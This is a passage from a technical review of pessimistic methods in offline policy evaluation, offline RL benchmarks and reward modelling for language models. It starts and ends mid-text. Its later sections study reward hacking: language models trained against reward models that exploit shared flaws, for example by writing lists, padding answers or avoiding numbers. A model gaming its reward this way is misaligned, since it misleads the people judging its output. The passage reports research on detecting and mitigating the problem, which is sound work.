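| Implicit exploration | 37% | 4% | 80 | 0 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 3.5% | 86 | 0 |
| Plain importance weights, no bound | – | – | 75 | 11 |
| Self-normalised weights, no bound | – | – | 85 | 10 |

With 256 records, empirical Bernstein guarantees a value of only about 0.07 for a policy worth 0.80, while logarithmic smoothing guarantees about 0.51. Theorems already guaranteed that logarithmic smoothing would beat implicit exploration and the second-moment bound, and in the experiment it did so by a small margin. Its advantage over empirical Bernstein is large, but Sakhi and colleagues set the clipping limit by a fixed formula. The gap might have been smaller if they had tuned the limit on a separate part of the data, as Thomas and colleagues did.

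Across about 500 combinations of dataset, noise level and policy, the average gap for logarithmic smoothing ranged from 6% on the largest dataset to 57% on the smallest. For empirical Bernstein, it ranged from 16% to 100%. These figures measure only looseness. They use the absolute size of the gap, so a bound slightly above the true value would count as very tight.

The policy choices are better evidence that pessimism can help. Ranking policies by their plain or self-normalised estimates led to a harmful choice about one time in ten, though only on datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples, while ranking them by any of the bounds never did. In this test, logarithmic smoothing also found the best policy as often as the self-normalised estimate did.

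But a rule can easily avoid harm if it seldom picks an ambitious policy. The Efron–Stein bound never made a harmful choice, but it also never found the best policy. The middle outcome, neither best nor worse than the behaviour policy, may include runs that kept the behaviour policy, since these weren't counted separately. Zero harmful choices in 110 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% at 95% confidence, even if we treat the runs as independent.

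The results of Sakhi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that tighter bounds select better policies. Implicit exploration and the second-moment bound are about equally tight, yet one selected the best policy 80 times and the other 35. On one dataset with five actions, the counts were ten and zero. A bound can be fairly tight on average and still rank policies badly if it penalizes the best policy more than the others.

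They then learned policies by directly maximising PAC-Bayesian bounds, using four image datasets with between 10 and 81 actions. Averaged over 200 scenarios, the bound based on logarithmic smoothing guaranteed 26% of the possible improvement over the behaviour policy, and the learned policy achieved 37%. The guarantee therefore covered about 70% of the real gain, although the policy still missed most of the possible improvement. Policies learned with implicit exploration were about as good, but their guarantees were weaker.

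When there are very many actions, the difficulty of optimising a pessimistic estimate may be a bigger obstacle than its looseness. The doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) reports good results from combining pessimism with exponential smoothing, but it also argues that a better estimate of a policy's value doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy, because the estimate can be too hard to maximise. Simpler objectives based on weighted log-likelihoods, which are easier to optimise, consistently beat more sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions. A company with a huge catalogue could therefore have a tight bound and still fail to find the policy that maximises it.

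### How much the settings matter

Every method has a setting that controls how pessimistic it is, and a user with only a fixed dataset can't check whether they chose it well. Gabbianelli and colleagues tested how much the choice of setting matters on the Letter dataset, which has a million examples, 16 features and 26 possible letters. The right letter always earned a reward, and each wrong letter earned one with a fixed, randomly chosen probability.

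They used a tenth of the data to train a simple regression model of the rewards, then built 20 behaviour policies from its predictions. These policies favoured the letters the model rated highly, and ranged from nearly random to nearly deterministic. For each policy they tried 20 settings between $10^{-10}$ and 1, and repeated everything ten times.

Implicit exploration and clipping both did well at most settings, with almost equal results. The third method, which subtracts an explicit penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, was far more fragile. Nearly deterministic behaviour policies gave some letters probabilities as low as $10^{-100}$. The penalty divides by that probability, so even at the smallest setting it could reach around $10^{90}$ for a single example, while no reward exceeds 1. The rewards then have practically no effect on what the learner does.

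This is good evidence against that particular penalty. It is weaker evidence that the choice of $\gamma$ doesn't matter for implicit exploration, because the result depended on sensible behaviour policies. When Gabbianelli and colleagues reversed the preferences, so that the behaviour policies favoured letters the model rated badly, implicit exploration did worse as $\gamma$ increased. The drop was largest for the most extreme policies.

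As in the earlier example of two treatments, a large $\gamma$ shrinks the estimates for rarely logged actions the most, even when those actions are the best. Gabbianelli and colleagues regard good behaviour policies as the most practical case. That is probably true of a mature advertising system, but a hospital may want to analyse its records because it suspects its current rule is bad.

### Which records favour pessimism

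Xiao and colleagues studied the same dependence in a simpler problem, with 100 options and no patient histories. The best option had a mean reward of 1, and the mean fell by about 0.01 with each option after it. Every reward had normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They compared pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules on four patterns of data, running each rule 500 times.

| Pattern of data | Best rule |
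|---|---|
| Best option has 30% of the records, the others share the rest equally | Pessimistic |
| Tenth-best option has 30%, the others share the rest equally | Pessimistic |
| Best option has one record in 10,000, the others share the rest equally | Optimistic |
| Ten best options have very few records, the others share the rest equally | Optimistic |

So pessimism does better than optimism as long as the behaviour policy favours a good option, even if it isn't the best one, but optimism does better when the behaviour policy hasn't tried the good options.

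The size of the loss matters, as well as which method performs best. If only the best option is missing from the data, a pessimistic method that picks the second-best loses 0.01, and if the ten best are missing, it loses at least 0.10. These figures depend on the rewards being evenly spaced. In hospital records with the same gaps, the loss could be much larger if one untried drug is far better than all the others.

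Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations with two options, one with more records than the other, and varied which option was better and by how much. Pessimism and optimism each did better on half the problems. When there were more options and a randomly chosen half or quarter of them were well sampled, pessimism did better on nearly all the problems, but in real records the well-sampled options aren't chosen at random.

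### How strict should an approval test be?

Older experiments tested pessimism in problems with many decisions in a row, where importance weights are much harder to control. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, used mountain car with up to 100 decisions and a behaviour policy that chose among three actions at random. A deterministic new policy can have a weight of 3 at every step, which multiplies to about $5\times10^{47}$ over 100 steps. Even a policy that copies the behaviour policy 90% of the time can reach a weight of 83 million, and with weights this large, Hoeffding's inequality gives bounds too loose to be useful.

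Jiang and Li therefore used an approximate rule. They scored each candidate policy by its estimated value minus $C$ standard errors, where a $C$ of about 1.65 corresponds to a nominal 95% bound. To produce 40 candidates, they trained models on between 20% and 80% of the data and mixed the policy from each model with the behaviour policy in ten proportions. The learner chose the candidate with the highest score on the remaining data, or kept the behaviour policy if no score exceeded that policy's value.

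The best setting for both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator was $C=0$, which means no pessimism. Nearly all the candidates were good, so any caution just delayed an improvement.

Jiang and Li suspected this and ran the experiment again with candidates trained to earn as little as possible. This time, a smaller $C$ made the learner less safe. With 5,000 recorded episodes, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as plain importance weighting for the same $C$, and in the original experiment it had gained much more. Changing $C$ therefore only traded safety against gains, while using a better estimator improved that trade-off.

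The right amount of pessimism depended on whether the candidates were good, which is what the approval test is meant to determine. Tuning $C$ on the first experiment would have removed the protection needed in the second.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) compared their method with earlier ones in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. One test used a 25-square grid on which an agent moves with some randomness. They generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each with every method, and calculated each policy's true performance. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%. The second average matters for safety because a method can do well on average and still produce a very poor policy from one dataset in a hundred.

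Laroche and colleagues included the lower-bound method of Thomas and colleagues among the competitors. They tried three versions of it with a range of values for $\delta$ and reported the best result, which came from $\delta=0.9$. In their notation the confidence level is $1-\delta$, so this is a 10% bound, which may be wrong on nine datasets out of ten.

With Hoeffding's inequality, moving from $\delta=0.05$ to 0.9 makes the margin about five times smaller. With a t-test it makes the margin negative, so the "lower bound" is about 1.28 standard errors above the estimate. The method did best at a setting that removed almost all of its guarantee. The stricter settings probably rejected too many useful policies, as in the first mountain car experiment. Laroche and colleagues could discover this only because they knew the true values. A hospital couldn't tune $\delta$ this way without trying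 the policies on patients.

Two other competing methods had a similar problem. Both required a policy to pass a safety test before deployment, and no policy ever passed. Laroche and colleagues reported the performance of the rejected policies anyway.

Laroche and colleagues' own method trains a new policy but copies the behaviour policy's probability for any action with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records in that state. It beat the competitors on average performance and on the worst runs. Its theorem limits the loss relative to the behaviour policy without requiring every action to reach $N_\wedge$ records, but the limit is useful only if $N_\wedge$ is very large. For the 25-square grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, keeping that loss below a tenth of the largest possible return requires an $N_\wedge$ of about 33 million, unless the fitted model predicts an improvement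 that offsets part of the loss. With a threshold that high, the method would copy the behaviour policy on any realistic dataset, and they instead treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to be tuned. They also tested a variant that may use an action with too few records less often than the behaviour policy does, but never more often. This variant has no safety theorem, but it was even safer than the original in the experiments.

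These results are from 2016 and 2019, and the bounds have improved since. In the 2024 tests, logarithmic smoothing gave useful guarantees with a few hundred records, so nobody evaluating a single decision needs to settle for 10% confidence. But those tests involved one decision per patient, so they don't show that the newer bounds would make an approval test over 100 steps workable.

### What the simulators leave out

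In all the tests with logged actions, a computer chose the actions, so the exact probability of each choice was known. A hospital has to estimate that probability, and tight bounds leave little room for error. With 16,384 records, the bound from logarithmic smoothing was 3.5% below the true value. If the log had understated every probability by 10%, the importance weights would have been 11% too high, enough to push the bound above the true value. The empirical Bernstein bound was looser, at 14% below the true value, so it would probably have stayed below it, although neither bound's proof covers this kind of error.

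The simulated world also stays the same after the policy is deployed. In the test with 18 actions, the bound was about 0.77 for a policy worth 0.80. If the right action's success rate then fell from 80% to 76%, the bound would be too high, though it was correct when computed. Sakhi and colleagues leave to future work the case where data aren't independent draws from one source.

A simulator fitted to real records can still favour an estimator that shares its assumptions. Jiang and Li studied a charity's emails to possible donors, using 3,754 recorded sequences of 22 steps. Nobody knew what a different email policy would have earned, so they fitted a simulator to the records and treated it as the truth. The simulator assumed that each feature of a donor changes independently of the others. One of the estimators they tested used a model with the same assumption, fitted in the same way, so it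 described almost perfectly how the simulated donors change. It won every comparison. If real donors' features don't change independently, the experiment could not have shown it.

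## Experiments on offline reinforcement learning benchmarks

Small grids let researchers count how often a guarantee fails, but they don't show whether pessimism works when a neural network controls a moving robot. To test that, researchers mostly use D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets and matching simulators that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. In its best-known tasks, one of three simulated robots has to run forward as fast as possible. Episodes end early if the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker2d falls, but halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. Other tasks include walking a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze) and opening a door with a robotic hand (Adroit).

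Each running robot has five datasets. An untrained policy produced the "random" data, a partly trained policy the "medium" data and a fully trained one the "expert" data. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded during the medium policy's training, so it mixes many kinds of behaviour. "Medium-expert" combines medium and expert data.

Researchers train a policy on one dataset, run it in the simulator and convert its average return to a normalised score:

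$$100\times\frac{\text{policy's return}-\text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return}-\text{random policy's return}}.$$

A random policy scores 0, the reference expert scores 100, and a policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100. The score measures the policy's return in the simulator, not whether the critic underestimated that return.

### Conservative Q-learning's scores in 2020 and 2026

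Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that conservative Q-learning (CQL) often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. It did especially well in the mazes, where the robot gets a reward only at the goal. In the figures Kim and Oh quote, CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium-sized mazes, while behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored zero. CQL scored about 15 on the two large mazes. Its value estimates for the hopper also erred on the safe side, as the earlier comparison with actual returns showed.

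By 2026, CQL had become a baseline for newer methods. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) compared the scores of a new method, also called UNIQ, with published scores for other methods on nine datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert for each running robot). The table gives the averages, along with the average for Kim and Oh's method, which combines CQL with Peng's Q(λ).

| Method | Year | Average score |
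|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 50.4 |
| CQL | 2020 | 78.3 |
| IQL, which learns values from recorded actions only | 2021 | 81.6 |
| UNIQ | 2026 | 85.2 |
| ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two critics | 2023 | 89.7 |
| EDAC, which uses the lowest estimate from many critics | 2021 | 92.9 |
| CQL with Peng's Q(λ) | 2026 | 92.9 |

The best average in the table has not risen since 2021. Small differences mean little, because scores for the same method can vary a lot between papers. On the hopper's medium data, CQL scored 53.0 in Kim and Oh's rerun and 59.1 in Upadhyay's table. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports 85.0 for CQL, using whichever of four penalty strengths did best in the simulator.

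### Too much pessimism, and three remedies

Upadhyay varied the strength of the penalty in UNIQ, which trains several value networks and subtracts $\kappa$ times their disagreement from each target. On the hopper's medium-replay data, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7, below the 29.8 that behaviour cloning gets. On the hopper's medium data, the same change raised the score from 45.4 to 54.9. These are single training runs, but they suggest that a penalty that helps on one dataset can sharply lower the score on another, even for the same robot.

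Kim and Oh found another sign of over-pessimism when they trained a policy with CQL and then let it continue learning from new trials. The policy's performance dropped at first, and it dropped more when $\alpha$, the strength of CQL's penalty, was larger.

Their remedy, published in May 2026, changes the targets that the critic learns from. For a recorded sequence of steps, the target at step $t$ is

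$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi)+\lambda\,y_{t+1}\big],$$

where $Q(s_{t+1},\pi)$ is the critic's value for following the learned policy from the next state. With $\lambda=0$ this is the ordinary CQL target. A larger $\lambda$ relies more on rewards that the behaviour policy really earned and less on the critic's own estimates. The experiments used sequences of five steps.

This also reduces how much the penalties accumulate. Suppose CQL lowers every estimate by 0.1 in each round of fitting. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimates end up 10 too low, because each target includes the next state's penalties. With $\lambda=0.5$ and long sequences, they end up only about 5 too low.

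The critic now estimates the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Kim and Oh prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the estimate is a lower bound on the mixture's value and the best such mixture does at least as well as the behaviour policy. These guarantees don't cover the learned policy by itself. If the learned policy is much worse than the behaviour policy, a lower bound on the mixture's value may overestimate the learned policy's value.

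Across all 15 running datasets, the new targets raised CQL's average score from 67.3 to 83.5. The average rose from 50.6 to 66.3 in the mazes and from 11.7 to 20.8 with the robotic hand, although the score in one maze fell from 84.0 to 68.6. On walker2d, the method was also less sensitive than CQL to the choice of $\alpha$. These results are good evidence that the method finds better policies, but higher scores don't show that its value estimates are more accurate.

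UNIQ, from June 2026, is designed to be more cautious only where the data are thin. It builds on IQL, which estimates a state's value as an expectile of the critic's values for the recorded actions. An expectile is a lopsided average controlled by a number $\tau$. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the expectile equals $\tau$, so a higher $\tau$ gives a more optimistic estimate. IQL uses the same $\tau$ everywhere, while UNIQ lowers it in states where its value networks disagree.

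UNIQ sets aside a fifth of the data to determine what counts as high disagreement. For each of these records, it computes how far the networks' value for the state is from the reward plus their discounted value for the next state. It uses the 90th percentile of these errors as the reference value for disagreement. With the settings for most of the tasks, a state whose disagreement is half the reference value gets a $\tau$ of 0.87, and one whose disagreement is twice the reference value gets 0.50.

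The yardstick comes from conformal prediction, which guarantees that if the networks stay fixed and a new record comes from the same source, the record's error will be below the yardstick with at least 90% probability. But UNIQ applies the yardstick to disagreement between networks, not to error. Upadhyay acknowledges that it serves only as a scale factor and gives no guarantee about any particular state.

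UNIQ beat IQL on all nine datasets, by 3.6 points on average. Upadhyay set $\kappa$ to 0 for two datasets and 0.5 for the rest, so the method still needed manual adjustment. The evidence that the calibration helps is weak. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the full method scored 59.3 with $\kappa=0$, while UNIQ without calibration scored 16.1 with $\kappa=1$. The full method scored only 13.7 when it also used $\kappa=1$. The 59.3 also comes from one training run, while the main results give an average of 101.6 over three runs that are supposed to include it. The other two would have to average about 123, far above any hopper score in the comparison, so the two figures probably come from different runs or scoring rules.

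Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different way to adjust how cautious the value estimates are. Their critic takes a confidence setting $\delta$ as an extra input. Its value $Q(s,a,\delta)$ should be the largest number that lies below the best achievable value with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the basic version, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of matching records. Changing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 therefore cuts the penalty by about half, without retraining the critic.

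During use, the policy shifts toward the settings of $\delta$ whose values fit the rewards and states it encounters. Hong and colleagues report that this beat existing conservative methods on Atari games and other tasks with a limited set of actions. But like CQL, the version that works with neural networks gives no lower bound for single actions. The adjustment also happens after deployment, so a policy that starts out too optimistic makes mistakes before it is corrected.

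Manual tuning is a problem for many offline methods. In *Quantile Q-Learning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method could perform much worse without a separate setting for each dataset. Their version estimates this setting for each state from the data. With its other settings fixed across the D4RL datasets, it matched or beat tuned competitors. This would be useful in a hospital, where there is no simulator for tuning.

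### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues found that some offline methods do well on D4RL even when the rewards are nonsense. They replaced the recorded reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained policies with five methods and scored them using the true rewards.

The five methods were CQL, IQL, PSPI, ATAC and the decision transformer. PSPI and ATAC use forms of pessimism backed by proofs. PSPI is a practical version of Bellman-consistent pessimism. ATAC trains the policy against a critic that is optimized to give it a low value consistent with the data. The decision transformer predicts actions from recorded sequences without explicit pessimism. The experiments involved training about 16,000 agents, and each reported score averages ten training runs with 50 test episodes per run. The table gives ATAC's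 scores on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Data average | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
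| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The result for the hopper's medium data is the most surprising. The true reward gives the robot one point for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so the negated reward favours falling over at once. Trained on the negated reward, ATAC still learned to hop forward almost as well as the reference expert, and better than with the true reward. Its episodes lasted 998 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data.

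Pessimism explains why the robot stays up. Li and colleagues removed the records of falls before training with the wrong rewards, so a fall takes the robot into situations the data doesn't cover. When every recorded reward is zero, staying within the data is worth zero, but ATAC's targets for unfamiliar situations can go as low as −200. The policy therefore avoids falling even though no recorded reward penalizes it. Li and colleagues call this behavior a "survival instinct".

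The hopper can't earn a high score just by staying up, but in its medium data the runs that lasted longest also went furthest, and scores were almost proportional to length. Hopping forward was the only way in those data to keep going for 1,000 steps. The halfcheetah's runs are all equally long, and its medium-expert data contain many ways to keep going, with scores from 0 to nearly 100. Staying within those data isn't enough to identify the best one, and training with the wrong rewards halved the policy's score. The halfcheetah's expert data again produced good policies with any reward, because almost all the behaviour in them is good.

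These comparisons are complicated by the removal of the falls, which changed the results even with the true reward. ATAC's score on the hopper's random data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards. CQL's score on walker2d's medium data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, so its scores of 1 to 15 with wrong rewards on that dataset are almost no evidence of how much it relies on the reward.

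The agents trained on wrong rewards also got some indirect help from the true reward. For each dataset and wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four levels of pessimism, except with the decision transformer, and kept the level that scored best on the true reward. They then trained ten new agents with that setting, so the reported scores don't include lucky tuning runs. But someone with only wrong rewards and no simulator would not know which setting to choose.

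The effect also appeared on 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm. On the peg-insertion task, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. Li and colleagues had changed the simulator so that an episode ended when the arm reached its goal, and a pessimistic learner treats such an ending as staying forever in states the data covers. They note that data from the original simulator, where all episodes last 500 steps, would not generally have this bias.

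### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it. It approximately maximises the reward in the dataset, $\tilde r$, among policies that never leave the data:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\text{ taking only actions and reaching only states that the data cover.}$$

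The proof uses the fact that many pessimistic methods have low regret for a family of rewards at once. These rewards agree with $\tilde r$ on the data but can be very low elsewhere. One of them heavily penalizes leaving the data, so a policy with low regret for that reward can't leave often.

How well the resulting policy performs depends on the data. Li and colleagues call a data distribution $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for any reward in a given class, every policy that solves the constrained problem comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's true value. The bias is infinite if an optimal policy produced the data, because a policy that stays within the data must then act optimally. Data from poor policies can also have a strong positive bias if the bad runs were cut short, as with the hopper.

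The main theorem combines the two parts. If the data cover the best policy and have a strong positive bias, a sufficiently pessimistic method learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in the class, and the policy rarely leaves the data. The analysis does not account for the difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network.

The definition of positive bias depends on the true reward, so nobody can check it from the recorded situations and actions alone. Li and colleagues estimate the bias by dividing the best return by the shortfall of the worst policy trained on zero, random or negated rewards. This requires running those policies and measuring their true returns. With ATAC's normalised scores and 100 as the best return, the estimate is about 12 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the halfcheetah's medium-expert data.

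### What this means for safety

One reassuring reading of these results is that a pessimistic learner should stay safe even with a badly chosen reward, provided the data contain only safe situations and some safe policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues point out that such a learner needs no examples of harm, which could be unethical to collect in medicine.

They tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which simulated robots and cars incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every record with a cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets. This simple filter was competitive, since the best specialised safety method for each dataset, chosen from an earlier benchmark, stayed within the limit on seven. But ATAC exceeded the limit on the other seven datasets, once by a factor of six, although its training data contained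 no unsafe steps. Deleting the unsafe records doesn't ensure that a policy can complete the task using only the behaviour that remains, or that a neural network will find such a policy.

The other reading is a warning that a high score on the hopper's medium data is no evidence that a method learned anything from the reward. This affects the 2026 results. Kim and Oh's largest improvement over CQL, from 53.0 to 99.7, was on this dataset, where ATAC had scored 94.0 with every reward set to zero. Their improvement from 47.0 to 66.6 on the halfcheetah's medium data is better evidence of learning from the reward, because no method that Li and colleagues tested scored above 44 there with a wrong reward. UNIQ's gains over IQL were at most 1.5 points on the halfcheetah's datasets and up to 8.1 on those of the robots that can fall, so UNIQ may mainly have learned to keep those robots upright. Li and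 colleagues recommend also training every method on wrong rewards to separate the two effects.

The survival instinct also makes biases in the data hard to correct. Suppose doctors gave a good drug only to men. A pessimistic learner trained on their records will avoid giving it to women, even with a perfect reward, because the records include no women who took it. Changing the rewards in those records doesn't help. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can pick up social biases in this way, and that with negatively biased data even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

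### What a benchmark can show about a guarantee

A benchmark can refute a claim of safety. The tests on SafetyGymnasium show that safe training data and a pessimistic method are not enough to ensure safety in practice. Benchmarks can also show which of several methods finds better policies on their tasks.

These benchmarks are much less useful for confirming that a 95% guarantee holds. Checking such a guarantee takes many datasets from the same source, but D4RL has only one for each robot and type of data. Retraining with a new random seed changes the network's starting point but not the data. Laroche and colleagues avoided this problem on their grid by generating a new dataset for every run.

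Ten runs are very few, even for detecting failures that come from training itself. If all ten produce a good policy, the chance that another run produces a bad one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The 50 test episodes per policy don't lower this limit, because they test the same ten policies.

Choosing the settings in the simulator also makes the test easier than real use. With random rewards on the hopper's medium-expert data, the setting chosen for PSPI averaged 101.1 over the two tuning runs and 58.8 over ten new ones. Li and colleagues caught this drop because they could train more agents and run them all. A hospital that picked a policy based on two promising trials would discover such a drop only after using the policy on patients.

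## Experiments with pessimistic reward estimates for language models

In the robot benchmarks, a simulator calculates the true reward of every step. The quality of a language model's answer often depends on human judgement, and asking people to judge millions of answers is too expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores $r$ for which the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

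$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then look for high-scoring answers, either by training the language model with reinforcement learning or by using best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers from an unchanged base model.

### Why the score rises while quality falls

Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question correctly half the time. The reward model scores correct answers 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, except for one answer in 1,000, which is wrong but scores 1 because the reward model overrates its layout. This reward model looks excellent on a typical sample of answers.

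| $N$ | Chance of returning a correct answer | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 1.00 |

This is reward-model over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of it. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They measured how far the answers had moved from the base model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. With $d$ as its square root, the true reward gained by best-of-N followed

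$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher-scoring answer is still better on average. If the two have equal variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Because of the optimizer's curse, the chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but choosing higher scores doesn't lower quality. For quality to fall, the errors have to be larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers, as in the table.

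More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

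where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 37%. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The limit applies to pessimistic methods too. They can prevent a decline, but they can't replace missing comparisons.

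### Ensembles

The first pessimistic method was to train several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagreed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean of the five scores with two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran the tests with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges.

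With best-of-N up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule over-optimised, while the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty was one-twentieth of the one needed with a single reward model.

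These tests again used a larger reward model as the ground truth. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to answers optimised against one of them, especially if their pretraining differed.

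Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum of several reward models' scores can be meaningless. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change any Bradley–Terry probability, so two models can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. They fixed this by adding a training term that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards zero.

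On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary ones from the same language model 85.3% of the time. Those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by one with separate pretraining won 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores generally did worse than combining them in other ways.

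Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited flaws shared by every member of the ensemble. When the ensemble rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, the share was roughly 8%, and preferred and rejected answers used lists equally often. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries without numbers, which left less to get wrong.

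### What disagreement can't detect

Write the score from reward model $i$ as

$$r_i(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+e_i(y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ is the model's own error. The variance between the models depends only on the $e_i$. However large $b$ is, it adds nothing to the penalty.

The penalty can even favour the flawed answer. Suppose an honest answer is worth 1, and the models' scores for it average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A padded answer is worth 0, but the models all overrate it, by 2 on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Subtracting the variance from each average leaves 0.75 for the honest answer and 1.99 for the padded one, so the padded answer's lead grows from 1 to 1.24.

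The same blind spot appears in a more general theory. In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the usual ensemble rules from one principle. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward, $p$, with a worse one, but pays $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence for doing so. The worst case is

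$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is so strong that $\tilde r$ is essentially the mean. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If $p$ is normal, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ that penalises departures from the starting model, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune, but they don't test this in experiments.

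Suppose five models score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.8. The formula gives 0.59 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.16 at $\beta=0.1$. For the same values of $\beta$, the normal approximation gives 0.60 and −0.20, and the second is lower than any model's score. But if all five models score the answer 1, the formula gives 1 at every $\beta$, because the adversary can only reweight the scores the models gave.

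Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show how much a variance penalty can help when the errors are not shared. In a simulated choice among three answers, ignoring the variance gave a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and penalizing it cut that chance to 0.15%. The proof behind their method assumes that every score's error averages zero, which rules out a shared bias.

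### Inference-time pessimism

In March 2025, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a method that doesn't use disagreement at all. It limits how much more often any answer can appear than it did under the base model. The target is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

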